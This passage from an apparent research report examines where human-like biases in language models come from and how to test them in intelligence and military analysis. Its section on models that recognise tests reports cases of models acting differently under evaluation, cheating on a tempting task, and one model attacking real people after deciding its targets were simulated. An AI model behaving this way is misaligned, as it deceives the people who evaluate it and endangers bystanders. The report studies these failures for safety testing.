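If causal masking causes primacy, networks without it should not show the same preference. State-space models offer one comparison because they carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens, so they need no mask. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested four transformers and three state-space or recurrent models with prompts in which one token kept recurring among random ones. After the recurring token's last appearance, they recorded the probability each model assigned to the tokens that had followed it earlier. The position of the earlier occurrences affected these probabilities in all seven models. Mistral, a transformer, favoured late occurrences and Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, favoured early ones, but no overall pattern separated the transformers from the other models.

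State-space models still read from left to right, which may matter more than the mask. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained networks from scratch to recall lists of 64 nouns in any order. A recurrent network, which also reads in sequence, tended to start with the first noun. T5, which reads the whole list in both directions, was about equally likely to start anywhere. The two networks differ in other ways too, so this only suggests that reading order matters.

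Diffusion language models differ from standard language models in both design and training task. They start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, and every token can draw on every other. Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025), in *Masks Can Be Distracting*, gave two of them, LLaDA and Dream, puzzles such as picking the adjective from three words. The prompt contained ten relevant examples, grouped in a block, and 40 irrelevant ones. Accuracy was highest when the relevant block was next to the question. When the researchers moved the question, the best place for the block moved with it, and the models showed no strong preference for examples at the start of the prompt.

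Dream also did better when the relevant examples were to the left of the blank. Its developers built it from the parameters of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, so this bias may remain from Qwen2.5's training with causal masking.

However, when Piskorz and colleagues measured influence instead of accuracy, both diffusion models showed the familiar pattern, in which the beginning and end have more influence than the middle. Influence and accuracy can therefore follow different patterns, so it is risky to infer where a model will make mistakes from Chowdhury's measurements or those of Herasimchyk and colleagues.

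Changing the mask in a trained model is a more direct test. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let the documents in a prompt attend to one another in both directions and ordered them by the model's attention rather than by their place in the prompt. They report that this eliminated position bias between documents and improved performance without retraining. Because the method ignores the original order by design, the result shows that the bias can be removed, but not how much of it the mask caused.

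### Training data and the training objective

The architecture determines which words can influence which others, but the network learns how to use them in training. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find a matching item among eight. Even when the match was equally likely to be in any position, the networks were biased towards early positions, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks. The networks reproduced the dip in the middle only when the training data put the match at either the beginning or the end.

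Salvatore and colleagues obtained a similar dip by changing the task. GPT-2 networks that had to recall only the last few words of a list developed a recency effect. Networks trained on both that task and recall of the whole list remembered the beginning and end better than the middle. The architecture was the same in each case, so the recency effect came from the task.

In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight retrievers, which are models that match a query to documents and do not write answers. Four used causal masking and four did not. The training queries had answers that were always at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of a document, and in all eight networks the preferred position matched the one used in training. For GPT-2, performance at the worst position was 59% below the best after training on answers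 at the beginning, but only 8% below after training on an even mixture. Across the eight networks, even mixtures reduced sensitivity to position by 56 to 87%.

A model could learn primacy from human text without learning any error of judgement. Yu and colleagues point out that news articles put the key information first. Giving early sentences more weight is therefore reasonable for a model trained on many such articles, but the model may also do this with a file of reports in no particular order.

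The usual training objective, predicting the next token, is separate from both the architecture and the training text. McCoy and colleagues (2024) link this objective to certain errors, which are more likely when the right answer is improbable text. The altered Monty Hall puzzle, in which several models wrongly answered "switch", looks like an example. Suppose texts about three doors recommend switching nine times as often as staying, and the details of the altered puzzle favour staying by four to one. A model that combined the two by Bayes' rule would still favour switching by nine to four, a probability of 69%.

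Moving the details to another part of the prompt would not fix this error. Removing the causal mask would not fix it either, because a network trained to fill in blanks in the same text would also learn that "switch" is the usual answer.

### The same behaviour in people

People also remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle. Salvatore and colleagues describe an explanation in which people remember recent items better because human memory adapted to a world where recent information is more likely to be needed again. For the advantage of first items, they cite a mathematical analysis in which starting from the beginning is the best strategy for recalling a whole list. Neither explanation involves a causal mask or requires people to have learned the habit by reading.

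*Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that primacy, anchoring and dependence on order are unavoidable in any language model with causal masking, and tests related predictions in two experiments with 464 people. The position of an anchor shifted people's answers by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52). Loading their working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind, strengthened primacy, and people with more working memory were less biased (r = −0.38).

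That correlation accounts for about 14% of the variation between people. It also points to a difference between people and models, since a transformer can look back at any earlier word in its prompt without having to remember it. But even if processing information in sequence causes primacy in both, the models would not have inherited it from human text. An analyst and a model could both give too much weight to the first report on a mobilisation for unrelated reasons.

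### What CogBias found inside the models

CogBias, the benchmark Huang and colleagues published in April 2026, compares four families of bias in three models from 2024. The last column of the table shows the results when the prompt included a debiasing instruction, such as to think carefully and rely only on objective facts.

| Family | Measure | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Effect of debiasing prompt |
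|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Average shift caused by the trigger, in points | −4.3 | −7.7 | −2.7 | Accuracy −4.4% |
| Information processing | Choices that depend on the order of the options | 30% | 56% | 66% | Position independence −0.9% |
| Social | Right answers to questions that tempt a model to use a stereotype | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% | Accuracy +5.9% |
| Response | Choices of the first option (37% by chance) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% | Position independence +40.5% |

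The instruction greatly reduced the preference for the first option but made the judgement biases slightly worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that the preference for the first option is a shallow habit from later training, which a prompt can override, while judgement biases are more deeply ingrained. The instruction may also simply be easier to follow on opinion questions, where a model only has to disregard the order of the options, than on judgement questions, where it has to work out what it would have answered without seeing the anchor.

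Both results depend on how the benchmark scores the answers. If p is the share of answers that choose the first option, position independence is 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|, which is highest when p is 0.5. A model that ignored order would choose the first option 37% of the time and score only 0.74, so the 40.5% improvement does not show how much of the bias was left. Accuracy on the judgement questions is the share of answers that match the model's answers without the trigger, so an instruction that changed the answers for an unrelated reason would also lower accuracy.

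Order effects appeared in both the information-processing and response questions, but the instruction strongly affected only one of them. Order effects may therefore have more than one cause, even within the same model.

Huang and colleagues then looked for the biases in the internal activity of Llama and Qwen. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from this activity whether a prompt encouraged or discouraged a bias. Their first probe was right more than 99% of the time, but it had only learned to detect the debiasing instruction. They then added instructions of the same form to both prompts, describing a mental shortcut as reliable in one and unreliable in the other. The new probes averaged 97.8% accuracy, but they may also have detected the instruction rather than the bias, because the two instructions had opposite meanings. Probes trained on one model did no better than chance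 on the other (49.7%).

Next, they tried to reduce the biases by subtracting the corresponding pattern from the models' activity. This lowered the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%. But subtracting random patterns also lowered it, and the learned patterns did only 1.6% better. For judgement biases, the change also lowered Qwen's scores on tests of general ability by 19 points. The experiment shows that disturbing a model's activity can reduce biased answers, but it is weak evidence that the researchers had located the biases.

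Even locating a bias precisely within the network would not reveal where it came from. Everything a model learns from text is stored in its parameters and affects its internal activity, so a bias inherited from people would be found inside the network just like one caused by the design. Huang and colleagues attribute the similarities between their three models first to the architecture and later to statistical patterns in the training data. All three models are transformers trained on large amounts of human text, so the similarities fit both explanations.

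### Which biases the architecture can explain

Causal masking is a good explanation for why order matters at all and why early information has an advantage. Song and colleagues connect it only with order biases like these. Masking could also be part of why reversing the premises affects human-like fallacies. Residual connections and positional encodings can explain some recency bias, although the training task also matters.

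Song and colleagues also report that older information disrupts models' recall of newer information much more than it does people's. They cite research that attributes such failures to attention spreading too thinly in complex tasks. This interference would be a serious weakness in a model that follows a crisis through a long series of reports. It would differ from confirmation bias because the model need not favour any particular belief.

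Anchoring is harder to explain by the architecture. A causal attention mask can explain why a number at the start of a prompt affects everything after it, but it can't explain why gpt-oss-120B, in Bose's test, anchored only when it had no information about the quantity.

None of these architectural accounts explains framing or loss aversion. A mask determines which words can influence which. It treats "you keep $500" and "you lose $500" identically when they appear in the same place in a prompt, and it doesn't give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The architecture might still play a part, because the two pretrained models with different framing scores in the experiment that swapped fine-tuning data also had different masks. Training one network with a causal mask and another without it on the same text would show whether the mask affects framing.

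## Designing tests for intelligence and military tasks

A military staff can check whether a model makes an error without knowing where the error came from. However, most of the evidence so far comes from business scenarios, number games and exam questions, which may be a poor guide to how a model reads reports of troop movements. Tasks that resemble analysts' work, and that analysts can also do, would provide better evidence.

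### Existing programmes and benchmarks

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has funded work on analysts' biases and, separately, on flaws in language models. Its *Sirius* programme, which invited proposals in 2011, aimed to create games that would train people to recognise and reduce six biases: confirmation bias, anchoring, projection, representativeness, the fundamental attribution error and the bias blind spot (noticing biases in others but not in oneself). According to IARPA's *Sirius Overview*, the first-phase targets were a 50% reduction in bias straight after training and 35% eight weeks later. The second-phase targets were 75% straight after training and 65% twelve weeks later. The plan included independent replication by Johns Hopkins University and a standardised test of the biases. A comparison between analysts and models needs a standardised test of this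 kind.

IARPA's BENGAL programme ("Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations") began in 2026 and will run for two years. Los Alamos National Laboratory is the testing partner, and five organisations, including IBM and Carnegie Mellon University, are each working on one or more of three topics: false statements by models, leaks of sensitive information, and unreliable sources. None of these topics covers human-like errors of judgement. An early leaflet, IARPA's *BENGAL* (2023), listed "biases" among the things the programme would study, but the current description of its aim mentions only threats and vulnerabilities.

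The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, has come closer to testing strategic advice. With the company Scale AI, it built a benchmark of 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) describe in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Experts wrote the scenarios for an "Actor A" and an "Actor B", and the researchers produced 66,473 questions by filling in the names of countries. In one scenario, Actor A has declared a border treaty void and Actor B considers the matter settled. The model must advise Actor A either to accept Actor B's position or to send troops into the disputed area.

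The seven models, all from 2024, differed significantly from one another only on escalation. Their advice also depended on which country they were advising. When given two options, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a summary for policymakers, states that the difference between countries reflects the training data. The paper itself only suggests this as a possibility, and the researchers did not test it.

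In many scenarios, changing the country's name also changes the opponent, so the test does not isolate the effect of the name. In the border dispute, the United States faces Mexico, while China faces Russia, a nuclear power. A model could sensibly advise force in one case and not in the other. Jensen and colleagues found much the same pattern when they used only scenarios that all five countries shared, but using shared scenarios does not make the opponents equal. A few scenarios without geographical limits appear more than 1,500 times in the data, which suggests that each of 40 countries is paired with every other (40 × 39 = 1,560). Comparing countries on those scenarios alone would be much fairer.

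The options offered also affected the models' choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards using force when the only alternative was not using it, but mostly chose to threaten force when that was an option. Jensen and colleagues accept that the scenarios have no objectively correct answers, and they have not yet tested people on them. The benchmark can therefore show that models give different advice, but not that the advice is mistaken or resembles human error.

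### Four tasks

Each task below changes something that should not affect the answer. The scenarios are invented, and a human comparison group answers the same questions as the model, with each person seeing only one version of a scenario. The test itself then shows which way people's answers shift, without relying on older experiments on other subjects.

| Task and error | What changes | What stays fixed | Score | Human comparison group |
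|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the number of vehicles at a depot (anchoring) | A randomly assigned file number, low or high | The reports, their margins of error and their order | Change in the estimate divided by change in the file number | Analysts who estimate the size of forces |
| Deciding between an exercise and an attack (confirmation bias) | The hypothesis that a coin toss assigns the model to defend first | The reports and how strongly each favours either hypothesis | Difference in the final probability of attack | Analysts who combine reports from different sources |
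| Predicting an adversary's decision (projection) | Whether the model's own government is cautious or accepts risk | The adversary's record, aims and forces | Shift of the forecast towards the model's own government's attitude | Specialists from two countries with different military traditions |
| Advising on a failing operation (escalation of commitment) | Who proposed the operation, and how much it has already cost | The chance of success, the future cost and the value of the objective | Change in the share of answers that favour continuing | Staff officers who have planned operations |

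The file number has to be random so that the model can't reasonably take it as a hint. The estimate can have a right answer if the designers state how reliable each report is. Suppose that a drone counted 100 vehicles with a standard error of 10, and an agent counted 140 with a standard error of 20. (All the figures in these examples are invented.) If the errors are independent, the best estimate gives each report a weight of one over its squared error:

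(100/10² + 140/20²) / (1/10² + 1/20²) = 1.35 / 0.0125 = 108.

If a model answers 112 when the file number is 50 and 122 when it is 250, its anchoring score is (122 − 112) / (250 − 50) = 0.05. The distance from 108 is also worth recording, because a model that always averaged the two reports would answer 120 and have an anchoring score of zero despite ignoring their reliability. Huang and colleagues list both kinds of measure for anchoring tasks.

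Some scenarios should include precise reports about the quantity to be estimated, some vague reports and some none, because gpt-oss-120B anchored only when it had no information about the quantity. Anchoring despite vague reports would matter more than anchoring without any, since an analyst would be more likely to trust an estimate based on reports.

In the second task, a coin toss decides which hypothesis the model defends. A supervisor's opinion might contain real information, but a coin toss contains none, so the model should reach the same conclusion whichever side it defended. Suppose that an attack and an exercise are initially equally likely. Of five independent reports, three are each twice as likely if an attack is coming, and two are each twice as likely if the troops are on exercise. The odds of an attack are then 2³/2² = 2 to 1, or 67%. A model whose estimate is 55% after defending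 "exercise" and 75% after defending "attack" has a score of 0.20.

The model could also choose one more report to read from a set that includes some evidence against the hypothesis it defended. This would test how the model searches for evidence as well as how it interprets it. In another version, the model reads a defence written by someone else. If its answer shifts as much as it does after writing its own defence, the cause is the one-sided argument in the prompt rather than the model's commitment to its own view. A version in which a commander suggests the hypothesis would measure deference separately.

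People have taken tests like this before. Penn State's *Games may help train intelligence analysts to overcome bias* describes exercises at the defence company Raytheon in which participants tried to work out who was behind a series of insurgent attacks, and why. Some participants showed anchoring and confirmation bias.

Projection is harder to isolate because an adversary might reasonably react to the other side's attitude. The scenario should therefore state that the adversary doesn't know that attitude and has already made its decision. Then telling the model that its own government is willing to take risks gives it no information about the adversary. Suppose the model forecasts the adversary's action on a ten-step ladder, and its average forecast is 6.5 when its government accepts risk and 4.7 when its government is cautious. The usual formula divides the difference by the ladder's range,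 which gives (6.5 − 4.7) / (10 − 1) = 0.2.

A weaker test would be to ask a model what it would do in the adversary's place and compare its answer with its forecast of the adversary's decision. The two could agree because the facts of the case point to one decision. The prompt also shouldn't describe the adversary as having the same skills and knowledge as the model, as the prompt in the number-guessing experiment did.

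The experiment by Barkett and colleagues with o4-mini is a useful template for the failing-operation test, but it changed several things at once. When the model had chosen the failing division itself, the prompt also included a warning that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on good judgement. The prompt left this out when a predecessor had chosen the division. The warning, rather than responsibility for the choice, could have made o4-mini more careful with the money.

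Tests that use the model as an adviser also need careful design. In another of their experiments, o4-mini never supported a vice-president's plan to put more money into a failing division, but it supported moving the money elsewhere in only 12.6% of trials. For successful divisions, it reportedly backed reinvestment in 5.6% of trials and a move to the weaker division in 85.8%, although it gave successful divisions about 70% of the money when it decided alone. Unless the labels in the results are wrong, its support for a plan did not reliably show what it would choose itself. A military version should therefore ask half the time whether to continue and half the time whether to withdraw, so that a general preference for "no" cancels out.

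Past losses are irrelevant only if they reveal nothing about the future. Heavy casualties may show that the enemy is stronger than expected, so the scenario must state a chance of success that already accounts for them. Suppose continuing would lose another 50 units of value for a 30% chance of gaining 100. The expected value is 0.3 × 100 − 50 = −20, whatever the operation has already lost. Some other scenarios should favour continuing, and others should be nearly balanced so that a small bias can show.

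### How many scenarios a test needs

Running more trials of one scenario says little about others, so the main decision is how many scenarios to write. The 95% interval for an average bias score is

mean ± t × (standard deviation) / √n,

where n is the number of scenarios and t is a multiplier that grows when n is small.

Suppose a model's scores for confirmation bias have a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.20 across scenarios (these figures are also invented).

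| Scenarios | Multiplier t | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.25 | −0.17 to 0.33 |
| 40 | 2.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 |

An average from 40 scenarios is enough to conclude that the model has a small bias in the human direction, but the same average from five is compatible with a large human-like bias, no bias or a moderate reversed one. Kraishan's study had five scenarios for each bias, which was enough to detect consistent effects such as anchoring but not small or variable ones. Reducing the margin of error to 0.04 would take about 100 scenarios.

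Comparing a model with people adds more uncertainty. Suppose people score 0.15 on the same 40 scenarios, and the difference between people and the model has a standard deviation of 0.25. The average difference is 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The test would show that the model has the bias, but not whether the bias is weaker than in people.

The scenarios should also come from several templates by different writers, since the interval doesn't allow for a flaw that all 40 share.

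### Finding the source of escalation

Escalation in a crisis needs a different kind of test because it is sometimes the right decision. A high or low escalation score is therefore not enough to judge whether a model's advice is good.

This affects how to read *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which tests ways to reduce escalation in the 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues. Elbaum and Panter reran the game with Mistral-7B, a small open model that played eight countries for 14 simulated days. The countries chose from 27 actions, which scored from −2 for conciliatory moves to 60 for nuclear escalation. Elbaum and Panter either lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, or added fewer than 50 words to the prompt. They ran the game ten times for each change.

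| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Request to reflect on balancing objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Request to reflect on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

In the unmodified game, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per run, or about six in total over the ten runs. Countries asked to reflect on de-escalation took none. Escalation still increased during the game, but the average score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

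Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They regard Mistral-7B as a hard test because its developers did little to make it safe. It could also be an easy test, since a model with less safety training may follow a new instruction more readily. They acknowledge that they used only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. Without that measure, a prompt that made every country surrender would have scored very well.

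The research summary had much less effect than the request to think about de-escalation. This fits League and Dawson's view that escalation depends on what a model is trying to do, rather than Panda and Reddie's view that it comes from gaps in the training text. But the 50-word summary was tiny compared with a model's training text and dealt mostly with signals and misunderstandings, not with how to end a war.

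League and Dawson complain that most wargames billed as analytic have too few runs and controls to support statistical conclusions. Models make repeated runs cheap, so a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors, is feasible. Three factors with two settings each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the same crisis:

- Red either has the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms or sets its own goals.
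- Red either chooses from a fixed menu or writes its own moves.
- Red's model has had extra training either on de-escalation or on an equal amount of unrelated text.

The training on unrelated text is needed because any further training could change how a model behaves. The text on de-escalation could include records of negotiated settlements and declassified discussions in which officials expressed doubts. Blue should follow a fixed script, so that differences between games come from Red. Raters who don't know which version of the model played Red would then rate all of Red's moves on one escalation scale.

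With eight versions of each of 40 crises, the experiment would need 320 games, or more if each game is repeated. Every game helps to measure all three factors, since each factor has two settings and half the games use each one. The crisis is still the unit of evidence, so the analysis should compare the eight versions within each crisis.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The goal increases escalation in every version | The instructions are a major cause, and a model that escalates in one game may not do so with different instructions |
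| The menu increases escalation in every version | Lists of options prompt moves that models would rarely propose themselves, so menu-based games overstate the risk in open-ended advice |
| Escalation rises sharply only with both a goal and a menu | Neither is enough alone, which could explain why Payne and League and Dawson got such different results |
| Extra training reduces escalation in every version | A model's general tendency depends partly on what it has read |
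| Extra training reduces escalation only when Red has a goal | The goal leads the model to look for a way to win, and the training text influences which ways it considers |
| None of the factors has a clear effect | Another cause, such as the story or a deadline, is more important, or the effects are too small for this number of crises to reveal |

Suppose, again with invented figures, that Red uses nuclear weapons in 10% of games with neither a goal nor a menu, 20% with only a goal, 20% with only a menu and 80% with both. If the two effects added up, the last figure would be 30%, so the combination accounts for 50 extra percentage points. Testing each factor without the other would have missed those 50 points.

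If extra training reduced a bias, that would support Panda and Reddie's explanation but not prove it, because training on new text can also change a bias that came from another source, such as human ratings.

The goal also needs a control, since any explicit goal might make a model act more decisively. Some games could give Red a goal such as keeping its trade routes open, in a prompt of the same length. People should also play some versions. League and Dawson note that wargames give human players a strong bias towards action, so some of the models' escalation may come from the game's format.

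### Memorised cases and secret data

Real crises make convincing scenarios, but a model's training data probably includes accounts of them. If the model recognises the October 1973 war despite changed names, it can predict the attack from those accounts. A high score would then reflect memory, and the test could miss confirmation bias that a scenario with a fictional rival might reveal.

Designers can test whether a model is recalling a historical case by changing details so that the right conclusion reverses. For example, a version of the 1973 file could show that Egypt had no missiles to protect its troops and was already sending its reserves home. A model that predicted an attack with the same confidence would probably be recalling the war instead of using the reports. Designers can also use events from after the model's training data ends, provided the model cannot search for them.

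Keeping the questions secret prevents future models from learning the answers. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues withhold most of their dataset and publish only examples and a description of how they made it. But outsiders can't check the unpublished questions for errors. Outsiders could work out the problem with the opponents in the border dispute only because that scenario was published. A test based on classified reports would be even harder to check, and people without clearance couldn't join the comparison group.

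A partial solution is to write two sets of scenarios from the same templates, publish one and keep the other secret. If models score similarly on both, the public set is a reasonable guide to the secret one. A much better score on the public set would suggest memorisation. An independent laboratory with clearance could run the secret set, as Los Alamos runs the tests for BENGAL. The designers could publish questions once they stop using them.

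### Models that recognise a test

Invented scenarios reduce memorisation, but they may look artificial. Recent models often recognise when they are being tested, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute. Chinese models now do this too. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

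Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour, and any change is not always an improvement. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one both changed its performance substantially, but in opposite directions.

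A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task that tempted the model to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% of attempts, while for the older Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. But the line also hinted at the purpose of the test, so the results may still be consistent. The experiment covered a single task, and its author calls it very tentative.

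A model's internal activity can reveal that it suspects it is being tested, even if it never writes this down. Anthropic's investigators found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of behavioural audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

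A model that recognizes a test of bias could score as either more or less biased as a result. It may ignore the file number if it guesses that the number is an anchor, but gpt-oss-120B showed a large framing effect when the prompt named the experiment. Designers should therefore run some scenarios in four versions: one that doesn't mention a test, one that says it is a test, one that gives the test's true purpose and one that gives a false purpose. If the bias score hardly changes between versions, recognition of the test is unlikely to explain the score.

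*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes replaying anonymised conversations from real use with a new model, which could make the tests more realistic. An intelligence agency could reuse requests its analysts had made to a model, adding the irrelevant number or changing who had proposed an operation. The prompts would then look like ordinary work, though the agency could not share them with outsiders.

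Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often argued, without good reason, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nobody real was involved. By the same reasoning, a model that orders a nuclear strike because it thinks the crisis is a game should not be excused, since it might also mistake a real crisis for a game.

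### The effect of advice on an analyst

An analyst usually makes the final judgement, so the combined error of the analyst and the model matters more than the model's error alone. A biased model can still improve the result. For example, if an analyst with an anchoring score of 0.20 averages their estimate with that of a model scoring 0.08, the combined score is 0.14. A model with a reversed bias of −0.20 would cancel the analyst's bias.

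Advice can compound an error when the analyst mistakes agreement for independent evidence. Suppose that an analyst and a model both read the same misleading report, and each concludes that the troops are on exercise with a probability of 70%. The model has added no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 70%. But an analyst who starts from even odds and treats the two judgements as independent will multiply their odds:

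(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) ≈ 5.4,

which is a probability of 84%.

An experiment on medical decisions shows how to study this with people. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who said they had medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. People changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.8% of cases on average across the models, with rates of 2.4% for GPT-5.1 and 6.6% for the worst of the small models.

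People whose first answer was wrong switched to the right answer 36.4% of the time when the model's answer was right and 17.4% of the time when it was wrong, so they did not just copy the model. Some may have found the mistake by rereading the question, and the experiment had no group that reconsidered without a model's help. In the explanations that Cheng and colleagues coded for signs of bias, the most common pattern was deference to the model as an expert source, found in 58.9% of them.

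An intelligence version should include that missing group. Analysts would first complete the four tasks alone. Some would then reconsider their answers without help, while others would read the model's advice first. If the bias score falls further with the advice than without it, the model corrects the analysts' bias. If it falls less or rises, the advice leaves them more biased than a second look alone would.

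Tests should also vary the wording of the advice. A model could accurately report either that 70% of similar mobilisations ended peacefully or that 30% led to war. If analysts reach different conclusions from the two versions, the wording has biased them, even though the model's estimate was the same.

Half the analysts who receive advice should tell the model their own view first, because some models defer to a user's suggestion. An analyst who mentions a suspicion to such a model may get it back and mistake it for an independent opinion.
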